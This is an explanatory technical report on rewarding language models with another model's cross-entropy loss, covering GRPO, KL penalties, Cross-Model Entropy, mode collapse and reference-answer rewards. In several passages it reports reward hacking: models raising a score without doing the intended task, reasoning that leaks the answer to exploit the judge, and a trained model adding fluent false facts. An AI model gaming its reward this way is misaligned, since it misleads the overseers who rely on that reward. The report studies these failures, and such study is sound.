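# Using one language model's cross-entropy loss to reward another: scoring, clipping and failure

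## How a language model's loss becomes a reward

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A chatbot produces its answers by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. The same network can also compute the probability of each piece of an existing text. The usual measure of the result is the cross-entropy loss, a number that is low for likely text and high for unlikely text.

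Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more probable. For language models, the score usually comes from human judgements or from a program that checks the answer, but it can also come from the loss of another language model. In this report, the judge model, or judge, is the model that supplies the loss (called the verifier in some papers), and the trained model is the one that learns from the reward (elsewhere called the policy, generator or player). The appeal of a judge is that it can score any text without a human label or an answer checker, but likely text can also be false, empty or useless.

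### From probabilities to a loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each position the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (Saunshi, Malladi and Arora, 2020) gives the example of "The food was", after which a model might put high probabilities on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

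Suppose a judge gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The text has probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1. The cross-entropy loss (xent) of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so the three losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. They add up to 2.30, which is also minus the natural logarithm of 0.1, because logarithms turn products into sums.

The loss is measured in nats. Each extra nat means that the text is about 2.7 times less probable, and an extra 2.30 nats means that it is ten times less probable. A token with probability 1 has a loss of zero, and there is no upper limit. A token with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 nats. The log-likelihood is the loss with its sign reversed, so a loss of 2.30 nats is a log-likelihood of −2.30. This form is convenient for a reward because higher values are better.

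Longer texts have higher total losses because they have more tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the mean loss, 0.77 nats in the example, and raising e to the power of the mean loss gives the perplexity, here 2.15. This means that the judge is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) compares a thoughtful answer with a mean loss of 0.6, or a perplexity of 1.8, to a vacuous one with a mean loss of 3.4, or a perplexity of 30. This single pair was picked to illustrate the idea, so it shows very little about how often better answers have lower losses.

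The loss on a text also depends on the text that precedes it. In *Cognitive Training for Language Models*, Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) write xent(x|y) for the judge's loss on a text x after reading a text y, counting only the tokens of x. If x is the solution to a problem and y is a good hint, the hint should lower the loss on the solution, and the size of the drop measures how much the hint helped the judge predict it. Much of reward design consists of choosing which text to score and which to give the judge as context.

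Saunshi and colleagues restate the standard result that a model's expected loss over a body of text is lowest only when its probabilities match the actual frequencies of the next word. Ordinary training therefore pushes a judge's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, and favours true statements only to the extent that they are more common in that text.

### Reading without answering

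To obtain the loss, a program feeds the finished text into the judge, which generates no text itself. A single forward pass (one run of the network from input to output) gives the next-token probabilities at every position, and the program looks up the probability of the token that appears there. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) note in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* that this saves work in training, because one pass over a known answer gives its log-probability and the model need not generate an answer of its own.

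Asking the judge for its loss in conversation does not work. In *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models*, Hongler and Emil (2025) give the example of asking a chatbot to estimate the cross-entropy loss on the sentence "what is your name". In their view, no language model of the time could answer this, even if it understood the question perfectly well. Sampling does not recover the loss either. As Hongler and colleagues point out, the number of samples needed to see a given text even once is on the order of one divided by its probability. That is ten samples for the three-token text above and about 10^33 for a hundred-token text with the same mean loss.

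Training with this reward requires direct access to the judge's token probabilities, which an open-weight model provides. The judge can be a raw pre-trained model that has never learned to follow instructions, because scoring text this way doesn't require it to follow any. The score is also deterministic in principle, whereas a sampled verdict can change from one draw to the next.

### Other places a reward can come from

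An outcome reward comes from checking a result. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the two standard cases as code that passes its unit tests and mathematics problems with a correct solution. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) uses the simplest version, a reward that is 1 if and only if the answer to a mathematics question is right. Such a reward tracks correctness directly, at least when the checker is sound, but it can only be used where a checker is available.

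A reward model is a network that learns to predict human preferences. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed human labelers four continuations of a text and had them pick the best. They then trained a network, built on a language model, to score the chosen continuation higher than the other three. The score is a single learned number, not a probability of the text. Such labels are costly and noisy. The project used about 5,000 comparisons for writing style and 60,000 for summaries. On the four-way comparisons for sentiment and for one summarization dataset, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

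A language model can also judge an answer by writing a verdict. It receives the answer along with instructions and generates a grade or a preference, which a program uses as the reward. Gorbett and Shirazi use both kinds of judge in one project. Their training reward comes from the loss of a small frozen model, which generates no text. To evaluate the finished models, they have GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A written verdict can follow explicit instructions about accuracy or helpfulness, whereas the loss depends only on how likely the answer is under the model, given the preceding text.

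A reward can also be the negative of a cross-entropy loss on a judge's verdict rather than on the answer. In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a frozen judge decides whether a text is distinguishable from another source, and the reward is the log-probability of the verdict that the model is trained to obtain. If ℓ1 is the judge's raw score for that verdict and ℓ0 its raw score for the opposite one, the reward is ℓ1 − log(e^ℓ0 + e^ℓ1). When the two scores are equal, the reward is log(1/2), or about −0.69. Because the loss is computed on the verdict, an improbable text can still score well.

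### Turning scores into training

Reinforcement learning on text runs in a loop. The trained model receives a prompt and writes several answers, which differ because each token is drawn at random. The judge gives each answer a number, its reward. An update then moves the trained model's weights along the gradient of each answer's log-probability (the direction that makes the answer more likely), multiplied by the answer's reward. The judge's weights normally stay fixed.

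Log-likelihoods are never positive, so using them directly as rewards pushes down the probability of every sampled answer, though less for good answers than for bad ones. Subtracting a baseline fixes this by reinforcing the answers that score above it. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a separate network to estimate the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), by Zhihong Shao and colleagues, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes that network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves memory, but practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt because it estimates an answer's value only by comparison with the rest of the group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per question.

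Say a judge assigns four answers losses of 1, 2, 2 and 3 nats. The rewards are −1, −2, −2 and −3, and their average is −2. Subtracting the average from each reward gives the advantages, which are +1, 0, 0 and −1. GRPO in its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.71, which gives +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. When the reward is one number per answer, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The update makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely.

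Subtracting the average reward for a prompt cancels any amount that is the same for all its answers, so a uniformly high or low loss gives no training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Losses of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 2, 2 and 3, although the judge scored the first four answers almost equally. *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (Renard, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average but skips the division, so a gap of a tenth of a nat stays small.

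(GRPO usually includes a step called clipping, which limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. That step restrains the update and is separate from clipping the judge's scores.)

The other standard ingredient is the KL penalty. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures in nats how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty charges the trained model for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues subtract it from the reward:

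R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the original reward, π the trained model and ρ the reference model. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. If the trained model is 100 times more likely than the reference model to give an answer, the logarithm is 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46. GRPO normally puts the penalty in the training loss instead of the reward, for the same purpose. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04.

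Ziegler and colleagues use the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the trained model within the range of texts where the reward is still valid. In their style tasks, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. When they rewarded positive sentiment, letting the model drift further from its starting point increased the reward but made the text less natural.

*Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops the penalty for simplicity and to save memory, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it when training against a rule-based checker of mathematics answers. The case for omitting it looks weaker when the reward is a judge's loss, because a language model's probabilities are not guaranteed to be reliable on text far from its training data, while a sound answer checker stays correct however strange the trained model's output becomes.

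Renard and colleagues use Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, as the starting point for the trained model and, in a frozen copy, as the judge. The trained model receives the first eight tokens of a story and a later 64-token stretch, and writes eight tokens to connect them. The judge scores the result by log-likelihood. Each training step uses four stories, with 8 or 16 attempts per story in the plain GRPO runs, and the judge does one forward pass per attempt. The frozen copy is also the reference model for the KL penalty, which has a coefficient of 0.1.

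### Early uses and the recent revival

Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy. Wu and colleagues show that this training can be rewritten as a one-step form of reinforcement learning, in which the token that comes next in the text gets a positive reward and all others get zero. In that case, the loss is computed on text that people wrote. About ten years ago, machine translation researchers went further and used the loss as a reward for text that the model being trained had written or helped to predict.

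Human-made sentence pairs for translation are expensive, while text in a single language is nearly unlimited. In *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, Xia, He and colleagues (2016) therefore trained translation models in both directions on single-language text. The English-to-French model translates an English sentence, and a frozen French language model scores the translation by its log-likelihood, which rewards natural French. The French-to-English model gives a second score, the log-probability of the original English sentence given the translation, which rewards keeping the meaning. The reward is a weighted sum of the two scores.

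Starting from a tenth of the 12 million available sentence pairs, the French-to-English system reached 27.50 on the test data in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. A conventional system scored 22.27 with the same tenth and 27.49 with all the pairs. Credit for this should go mostly to the reward for recovering the original sentence. Fluent French is easy to produce if it doesn't have to translate anything, and cross-validation led the researchers to give the fluency score a weight of just 0.005 and the recovery score 0.995.

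Translation researchers continued to use this method for some time. *Zero-Shot Dual Machine Translation* (2018) uses the same two-part formula and calls the language model's part the "fluency reward", and *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) reports using dual learning in a large news translation system. Ziegler and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2019 on summarization and long-form generation that rewarded text using models of coherence learned from existing writing. This reward is closely related to the fluency score.

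Interest revived in 2025 and 2026 for a different reason. Outcome rewards had brought large gains in mathematics and programming, and researchers wanted similar training for tasks where no program can check the answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues name long-form proofs and open-ended writing as cases that right-or-wrong rewards do not naturally cover. They list several 2025 methods, including VeriFree, JEPO, RLPR and NOVER, that reward a model according to the probability of a known answer. These methods need no checker, but the data must still include the answer. Gorbett and Shirazi want to do without the answer as well. They object to human preference labels because of cost and reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. They also object to self-referential rewards, which are based on the trained model's own confidence or on agreement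 among its answers, because these can reinforce an error that the model makes consistently. Finally, they argue that open-weight models are now good enough to act as judges, which was hardly true of the recurrent networks of 2016.

Recent methods use the parts of that early translation reward separately and extend them. One scores the trained model's own text by the judge's loss on it, as in Gorbett and Shirazi's cross-model entropy. Another fixes a target text, such as a reference answer, and rewards the trained model for writing something that makes the target more likely. A third adds and subtracts several losses to get a single score, as in Hongler and Emil's cross-entropy games.

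## Rewarding text that the judge finds likely

The simplest reward of this kind is the judge's log-likelihood of the trained model's answer. Gorbett and Shirazi use this reward to train small models on open-ended instructions. They call it Cross-Model Entropy (CME) because a second model, usually from a different family, scores the answer.

### How Cross-Model Entropy scores an answer

Most reward schemes give a whole answer one number, but CME gives every token its own. If y(i,t) is the token at position t in the i-th answer to a prompt x, its reward is

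r(i,t) = log J( y(i,t) | x, y(i,<t) )

where J is the judge's probability and y(i,<t) stands for the earlier tokens of the same answer. This is minus the judge's loss on the token.

The formula requires both models to split text into the same tokens, and models from different families usually don't. Gorbett and Shirazi give the example of "unhappiness", which the trained model might split into "un" and "happiness" and the judge into "unhappy" and "ness". CME lines up the characters and divides each judge token's log-probability among the trained model's tokens in proportion to the overlap. Two of the seven letters of "unhappy" fall inside "un", so "un" receives 2/7 of that token's log-probability. "Happiness" receives the other 5/7 and all of the log-probability of "ness". If the judge's two log-probabilities were −3.5 and −0.2, the trained model's tokens would get −1.0 and −2.7, which still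 add up to −3.7. Averaging the judge's tokens inside each of the trained model's tokens would change this total, and the reward would depend on how finely the judge's tokenizer splits a word.

GRPO then compares the eight answers to a prompt position by position, so each token gets its own advantage. This is rather odd, because the fortieth token of one answer is compared with the fortieth tokens of seven others, which may be in the middle of unrelated sentences. A token also gets no credit for making the text after it easier to predict, because its advantage contains only its own loss. Gorbett and Shirazi describe the token-level version as a heuristic. They also give a simpler variant, which averages the judge's loss over the whole answer and needs no alignment.

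### What the experiments found

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Before this training, some had only been pre-trained, one had also had supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example answers), and others were finished instruction-following models. Training made one pass over 5,000 instructions from UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with rated answers, and didn't use the answers or ratings.

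The judge was a frozen Gemma model, but it is unclear which one. The main text names gemma-3n-E4B-it, the comparison of judges names gemma-4-E4B-it, and the appendix names gemma-3-1b-it.

Each model answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the answers in pairs, in random order. A tie counts as half a win, and each win rate below is the average of the two graders' results. In the last two columns, the opponent is the finished instruct model from the same family. The exception is OLMo, where the opponent is a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

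| Starting model | CME model against starting model | Starting model against finished model | CME model against finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71.4% | 23.0% | 34.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B SFT | 61.4% | 40.8% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 61.2% | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.0% | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 53.3% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 52.5% | – | – |

Models trained with CME beat their starting models in every comparison. But with 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points, so the two results for finished instruct models are within two standard errors of a draw. The evidence is much stronger for models not yet trained to follow instructions, although the Llama model in that group beat its starting model but did no better than it against the instruct model.

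Gorbett and Shirazi say that CME matches DPO on the OLMo model, which seems generous. The CME model wins 44.0% of comparisons with the DPO model, which puts it twelve points behind and more than three standard errors from a draw. The SFT model already won 40.8% before CME training. The claim looks better when the opponent is gemma-3-1b-it, against which the SFT model wins 31.0%, the CME model 36.2% and the DPO model 37.6%. CME recovers some of the benefit of preference data without using any, but how much depends on the opponent.

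Gorbett and Shirazi tested whether the gain comes from the judge's knowledge of language by training Qwen2.5-0.5B with eight different judges, one of which had random weights. The model trained with the random judge still beat the starting model 55.8% of the time, while those trained with the other judges beat it between about 59% and 70.0% of the time. Against the instruct model, the starting model won 23.0% of the time, the model trained with the random judge won 22.8%, and the model trained with the best judge won 34.0%. The judge's knowledge therefore does contribute to the gain, but a direct comparison with the starting model overstates how much.

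That control matters particularly for a Qwen model because, in earlier work cited by Gorbett and Shirazi, Qwen mathematics models improved under random rewards, whereas Llama and OLMo models did not.

Larger judges generally gave better results. The 270-million-parameter Gemma was the worst of the real judges, while gemma-4-E4B-it tied for the best result against the starting model and had the best result outright against the instruct model. But within the Qwen family, moving to a 1.5-billion-parameter judge brought no further gain. Using Qwen2.5-0.5B as its own judge gave 63.0% against the starting model and 25.2% against the instruct model. With one trained model and so few judges, it's hard to separate the effect of size from that of family.

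The paper also compares CME with RENT, a method that rewards the trained model's own confidence. CME does better in all six comparisons in the table. With the pre-trained Qwen model, for example, CME's win rate against the instruct model is 34.0% and RENT's is 16.0%. According to the limitations section, however, the project did not run RENT directly, which contradicts the table. The RENT results are also odd. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct beats the pre-trained Llama 92.8% of the time with no extra training. After RENT training, it supposedly beats the same opponent only 67.0% of the time, even though it wins 50.5% of the time against the version without that training. Graders' preferences don't have to be consistent across opponents, but a gap this large makes the comparison hard to rely on.

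### What the reward optimises

Suppose that the reward is the summed log-likelihood of the whole answer and that nothing else constrains training. Averaged over the trained model's answers, it splits into two parts:

E[log J(y|x)] = −KL(π ‖ J) − H(π)

π is the trained model's distribution over answers. KL(π ‖ J) is its divergence from the judge, called the reverse KL because the average runs over the trained model's answers rather than the judge's. H(π) is the entropy, which measures how varied the answers are, in nats. The identity follows from adding and subtracting log π(y|x) inside the average.

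Both terms have a minus sign, so the reward rises when the trained model moves closer to the judge and also when its output becomes less varied. Gorbett and Shirazi give this identity and conclude that the reward moves the trained model towards the judge. The entropy term changes where the model ends up, as a small example shows.

Suppose the judge gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A trained model that copies these probabilities exactly has a divergence of zero and an average reward of −1.03. A model that always gives the first answer has a divergence of 0.69, but its entropy is zero, so its average reward is higher, at −0.69. No model can have a higher average, because −0.69 is the largest reward for any single answer. Unless something else in training offsets this reward, the optimum is to always produce the judge's single most likely text.

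The usual counterweight is the KL penalty, which keeps the trained model near a frozen reference model ρ. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising an expected reward in the first place, and that the penalty merely opposes it. With a penalty of weight β, training maximises

E[R(y)] − β KL(π ‖ ρ)

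for a reward R. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof of the optimum. Hold the prompt fixed, require the probabilities to add up to one, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero. The result is log π(y) = log ρ(y) + R(y)/β + a constant. Taking exponentials and putting in R(y) = log J(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ ρ(y) · J(y)^(1/β)

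At the optimum, the trained model's distribution is proportional to the reference distribution multiplied by a power of the judge's probability. At β = 0.1 the power is ten. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and the judge gives one an advantage of one nat, the trained model produces that answer e^10, or about 22,000, times as often as the other. In the three-answer example, if the reference model has no preference, the first answer has a probability of 50% under the judge and 99.4% under the trained model. An answer would need a ten-nat advantage under the reference model to cancel a one-nat disadvantage under the judge.

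GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, apply the same odds formula to rewards in general. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer 2.6 × 10^43 times more likely. They conclude that the objective itself often causes the loss of variety, which would occur even with perfect optimisation and unlimited computing power.

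GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which can weaken the effective penalty further. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, this multiplies every reward difference by ten, so β = 0.1 acts like β = 0.01.

Gorbett and Shirazi write that a KL anchor limits the drift towards the judge, but the settings they list in the appendix to the CME paper set β to zero, which turns the anchor off. They saw no collapse, plausibly because training was short. The listed batch size implies only about 310 updates. They acknowledge that longer training might lead to collapse or to answers in the judge's style, and that they did not test this.

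### Distillation restores the entropy term

A small change to the reward removes the pressure towards a single text. In on-policy distillation, a small model (the student) writes answers and learns from the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) gives them. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the reward

r(y) = log J(y) − log π(y)

with the teacher in the place of the judge. An answer loses value as the student produces it more often. The average of this reward is exactly −KL(π ‖ J), which reaches its maximum of zero when the student copies the teacher's distribution. In the three-answer example, the faithful copy now earns 0 and the model that always gives the first answer earns −0.69, so the order reverses.

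Unlike MiniLLM, a 2024 method of this type, CME has no log π(y) term, so its optimum is a different distribution. Gorbett and Shirazi, however, present the two methods as closely related and describe the differences as operational.

*Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) connects the two objectives by giving the teacher's log-likelihood a weight of λ and the student's entropy a weight of 1 − λ. For each token, the best student distribution is then the teacher's distribution raised to the power λ/(1 − λ) and rescaled to add up to one. Equal weights give a power of one, which is ordinary distillation. As λ approaches one, the power grows without limit and the student's probability concentrates on the teacher's top choice. A λ of 10/11 gives a power of ten, the same sharpening as a KL penalty with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference model.

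Sharpening can be useful. Li and colleagues set λ separately at each position, higher where the teacher's entropy is lower. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, their formula gives a power of about 11 where the entropy is one nat. They distilled a four-billion-parameter Qwen model into one with 0.6 billion parameters and tested the student on 500 competition mathematics problems. The student averaged 47.8%, compared with 14.6% under ordinary reverse-KL distillation. The share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts also rose, from 53.4% to 71.4%, so the sharper target didn't remove useful variety. On general instructions, with the same sizes of teacher and student, a measure of overlap with reference answers rose only from 28.4 to 29.6. A mathematics problem normally has one correct answer, so concentrating on the teacher's most likely output does less harm there.

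Restoring the entropy term doesn't guarantee that the student's outputs will be varied. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) describes reverse KL as still biased towards students with lower entropy than their teachers, and reports no average increase in entropy in its language-model experiments. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this bias appears when the student is too limited to copy the teacher, and that a flexible enough model could match the whole distribution. Sampling can also make learning unstable. In a toy experiment in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, a student learning from an uncertain teacher kept changing its top choice and never settled on a top ten.

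### Why the most likely text is often bad

If a likelihood reward pushes a model towards the text that the judge finds most likely, it matters what that text looks like. Translation researchers faced this question years before anyone trained chatbots with such rewards.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a translation model's most likely output for each of 2,169 English sentences. Every extra token lowers the log-probability, so their search could abandon a partial translation as soon as its score fell below that of the best complete one. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most likely German translation was the empty string. Always taking the most likely output gave a BLEU score of 2.1. Ordinary beam search, which keeps only the ten best partial translations at each step, scored 30.3 because it missed the most likely output for 57.7% of the sentences.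 A stronger model still ranked the empty translation first for 25.8% of sentences. *Digging Errors in NMT* (Wu, 2021) cites this work and a 2020 paper by Meister and colleagues, and describes the empty string as a common highest-scoring output.

A sentence can have many good translations, so each one gets only a small share of the probability. At the mean loss of 0.77 nats per token used earlier, a particular 20-token translation has a total loss of 15.4 nats, or a probability of about two in ten million. If one training example in 10,000 has an empty translation by accident, an accurate model will give the empty string a probability of about one in 10,000, a loss of 9.2 nats. The empty string is then nearly 500 times as likely as that translation, although the model will almost never produce it when sampling. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, 2023) makes the general argument that a tiny amount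 of very predictable noise in the data can make the most likely text degenerate. On this view, a better judge would not necessarily solve the problem.

Repetition is the other familiar failure. Language models learn that phrases recur, so once a phrase has appeared, another copy of it can have very low loss. Yoshida cites a 2019 paper by Holtzman and colleagues among the studies in which searching for likely text produced degenerate output.

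The most likely text can be useful when the search for it is restricted. When Yoshida searched for the most likely output of a given length, the results were more fluent and more on topic than those of an unrestricted search. An approximate search that steered LLaMA-7B away from degenerate text also produced reasonable answers, although the model had no training in following instructions. But someone has to decide which kinds of text to rule out, and the likelihood doesn't identify them.

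Newer evidence comes from the story-bridging experiments of Renard and colleagues, which used reinforcement learning. After 8,000 steps of plain GRPO with β = 0.1, they examined eight samples for each of 30 stories. For 19 stories, the best sample only repeated the opening. One opening was "I live in Astoria, Oregon," and all eight samples repeated it word for word.

However, "a small town with a lot of rain" scored higher (−174.1) than the repeated sentence (−199.0). Renard and colleagues found this better bridge with a modified version of GRPO that uses the judge's gradients to propose single-token replacements. At β = 0.1, the formula for the optimum would make its log-probability 249 nats higher than the repeated sentence's, before counting the difference in their probabilities under the reference model. Plain GRPO did not find it because eight identical samples have identical scores,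 so only the KL penalty can still change the model.

So answers can lose variety because the optimum itself is narrow, or because training gets stuck on a narrow set of answers well short of it. Hongler and Emil consider it likely that no efficient general algorithm exists for finding a judge's most likely continuation, so the second problem should be common. But it can be temporary, and Renard and colleagues report that the repetition in the GRPO runs eventually stopped. Their score also covers the 64 tokens after the bridge, so it penalises a bridge that doesn't fit, which a reward for the answer alone can't do.

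### Summed and averaged losses

Adding up the losses favors empty answers because every extra token increases the total. Dividing the total by the number of tokens removes this length penalty but introduces another problem. The table gives invented losses for four answers to a simple question.

| Answer | Tokens | Summed loss (nats) | Mean loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, with only an end-of-text token | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
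| Direct answer | 10 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| Direct answer plus 40 tokens of fluent padding | 50 | 32.0 | 0.64 |
| Direct answer plus 190 tokens of repetition | 200 | 21.5 | 0.11 |

The summed loss ranks the empty answer first, while the mean loss ranks the repetitive answer first and the empty one last. Neither ranks the direct answer first. Adding a token always worsens the summed score, but it improves the mean score whenever the token's loss is below the answer's current average. Padding and repetition easily meet that condition.

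Stahlberg and Byrne tried the averaged score on about half of their test sentences. The translations with the best summed score were too short, at 0.74 times the reference length, and had a BLEU score of 27.2. Averaging corrected the length, to 1.03 times the reference, and raised BLEU to 36.4. Ordinary beam search without averaging still did slightly better, at 37.0, so the translations with the highest averaged score were not the best ones.

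CME's token-level reward doesn't directly penalise length, because it compares tokens only with others at the same position. It doesn't discourage needless additions either. Gorbett and Shirazi give one example of what can result. Asked for the capital of Australia, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answers "Canberra" and stops. The CME-trained version gives the same answer, then adds that Canberra is the country's largest city, that it lies on the northern coast and that it has more than three million people. All three additions are false but fluent, and a reward for likely text has no separate way to penalise the errors.

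Averaging also makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward. If the reward is the mean log-likelihood of an n-token answer but the penalty still covers the whole answer, the exponent on the judge's likelihood in the formula for the optimum drops from 1/β to 1/(βn). For a 200-token answer and β = 0.1, it drops from 10 to 0.05, so the averaged reward can have almost no effect even though the same β would barely restrain a summed reward.

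## Rewarding text that makes a known answer more likely

When the judge scores the trained model's own answer, a fluent false answer can get as high a reward as a true one. One way to avoid this is to score the reference answer instead, which is a correct answer supplied by the dataset. The trained model writes some reasoning, and its reward depends on how likely the reference answer is after that reasoning.

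In these methods, the model being trained usually also does the scoring, using its current weights rather than a frozen copy. The reference answer still comes from outside the model. A later section covers rewards that use no reference answer.

### Swapping in the reference answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called VeriFree. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 6, and the model reasons for several lines and concludes that it is 7. VeriFree replaces the 7 with 6 and runs the whole text through the model once. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the 6 at that position. VeriFree scores eight samples of reasoning per question this way, and training reinforces each sample that scores above the average of the other seven.

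The program must cut the model's output between tokens before splicing in the known answer. The model writes its answer inside a pair of tags, and the last character of the opening tag can merge with the next characters into one token. If the program cuts right after the tag, the spliced text may contain a token sequence that the model would never have produced. Zhou and colleagues cut one character earlier, at a point that no token in standard vocabularies spans. Cutting right after the tag made training unstable.

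Each update has two parts: one changes the probability of the reasoning, and the other raises the probability of the reference answer after that reasoning, much like SFT. VeriFree multiplies the second part by the reward, so it has little effect after bad reasoning. Methods based on log-probability normally give the second part a fixed weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues object that this fixed weight trains the model to write a reference answer of 6 even after reasoning that leads to 7.

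None of these rewards measures whether the reasoning is valid. Reasoning can also score well by simply stating the answer, a form of leakage that exploits the judge.

### Three ways to score the reference

VeriFree uses the probability of the whole reference answer a*, given the question x and the reasoning z:

R = π(a*|x, z)

If only one string counts as correct, VeriFree's reward equals the average outcome reward the model would get by sampling many answers after the same reasoning. For example, when the model gives that string with probability 0.3, a checker would return 1 for 30% of the samples and 0 for the rest. VeriFree returns 0.3 every time, so its reward is less noisy.

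Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, VeriFree raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training against a separate model that checked the answers gave 65.9%. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the two methods gave nearly equal scores of 46.9% and 47.0%.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, take the mean of the probabilities of the n reference tokens instead of their product:

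R = (1/n) Σ π(a*ₜ | x, z, a*₍<ₜ₎)

They argue that the product of the token probabilities is too sensitive to small differences such as synonyms. In their example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and slightly different reasoning raises the first probability to 0.05. The product becomes five times larger, while the mean rises only from 0.54 to 0.55.

RLPR then subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Subtracting the group average cancels this no-reasoning score, so the step can only matter through the limits, which set the reward to zero for any reasoning that makes the answer less likely. Without this step, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.7% on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics problems that require theorems.

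The third option is the log-probability of the reference:

R = log π(a*|x, z)

Kwiatkowski and colleagues test this log-likelihood reward and a version divided by the number of tokens. VeriFree's reward is the probability itself, which is the exponential of the log-likelihood and so lies between 0 and 1. JEPO takes the logarithm of the average probability across a group of reasoning samples.

A single unlikely token affects the three scores very differently. Suppose every token in a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.9, and one of them then falls to 0.01. The whole-answer probability falls from 0.35 to 0.004 and the log-probability from −1.1 to −5.6, but the mean token probability only falls from 0.90 to 0.81. This smaller drop is helpful if the token is a synonym, but less so if it is the digit that makes the answer right.

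### Long answers

Whole-answer probabilities become useless as answers get longer. A 200-token reference answer with a mean loss of 0.50 nats per token has a total loss of 100 nats and a probability of about 4 × 10^−44. Better reasoning might lower the mean loss to 0.45 nats, for a total of 90 nats and a probability of about 8 × 10^−40. The log-probability has improved by 10 nats, which is a big difference, but both probabilities and the gap between them are practically zero.

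VeriFree multiplies both parts of its update by numbers this small, so the model learns almost nothing. Dividing by the group's standard deviation could in theory restore the scale, but if one sample gave the answer a log-probability 10 nats higher than the others did, it would still get nearly all the credit, because it would make the answer about 22,000 times more likely.

With a six-token answer, the same two losses per token give probabilities of 0.050 and 0.067, a gap that training can use. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. The mean per-token probability doesn't shrink with length. If every token has the same loss, the mean is 0.61 for the first loss and 0.64 for the second.

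Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions without the length filter. Replacing the mean with the whole-answer likelihood cut accuracy on TheoremQA from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. They also ran VeriFree themselves, with its own data filter, because its published results covered only Qwen3. It averaged 49.4% over seven benchmarks, compared with 53.6% for RLPR, 52.6% for a rule-based checker and 40.9% for the untrained model.

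### The rewards side by side

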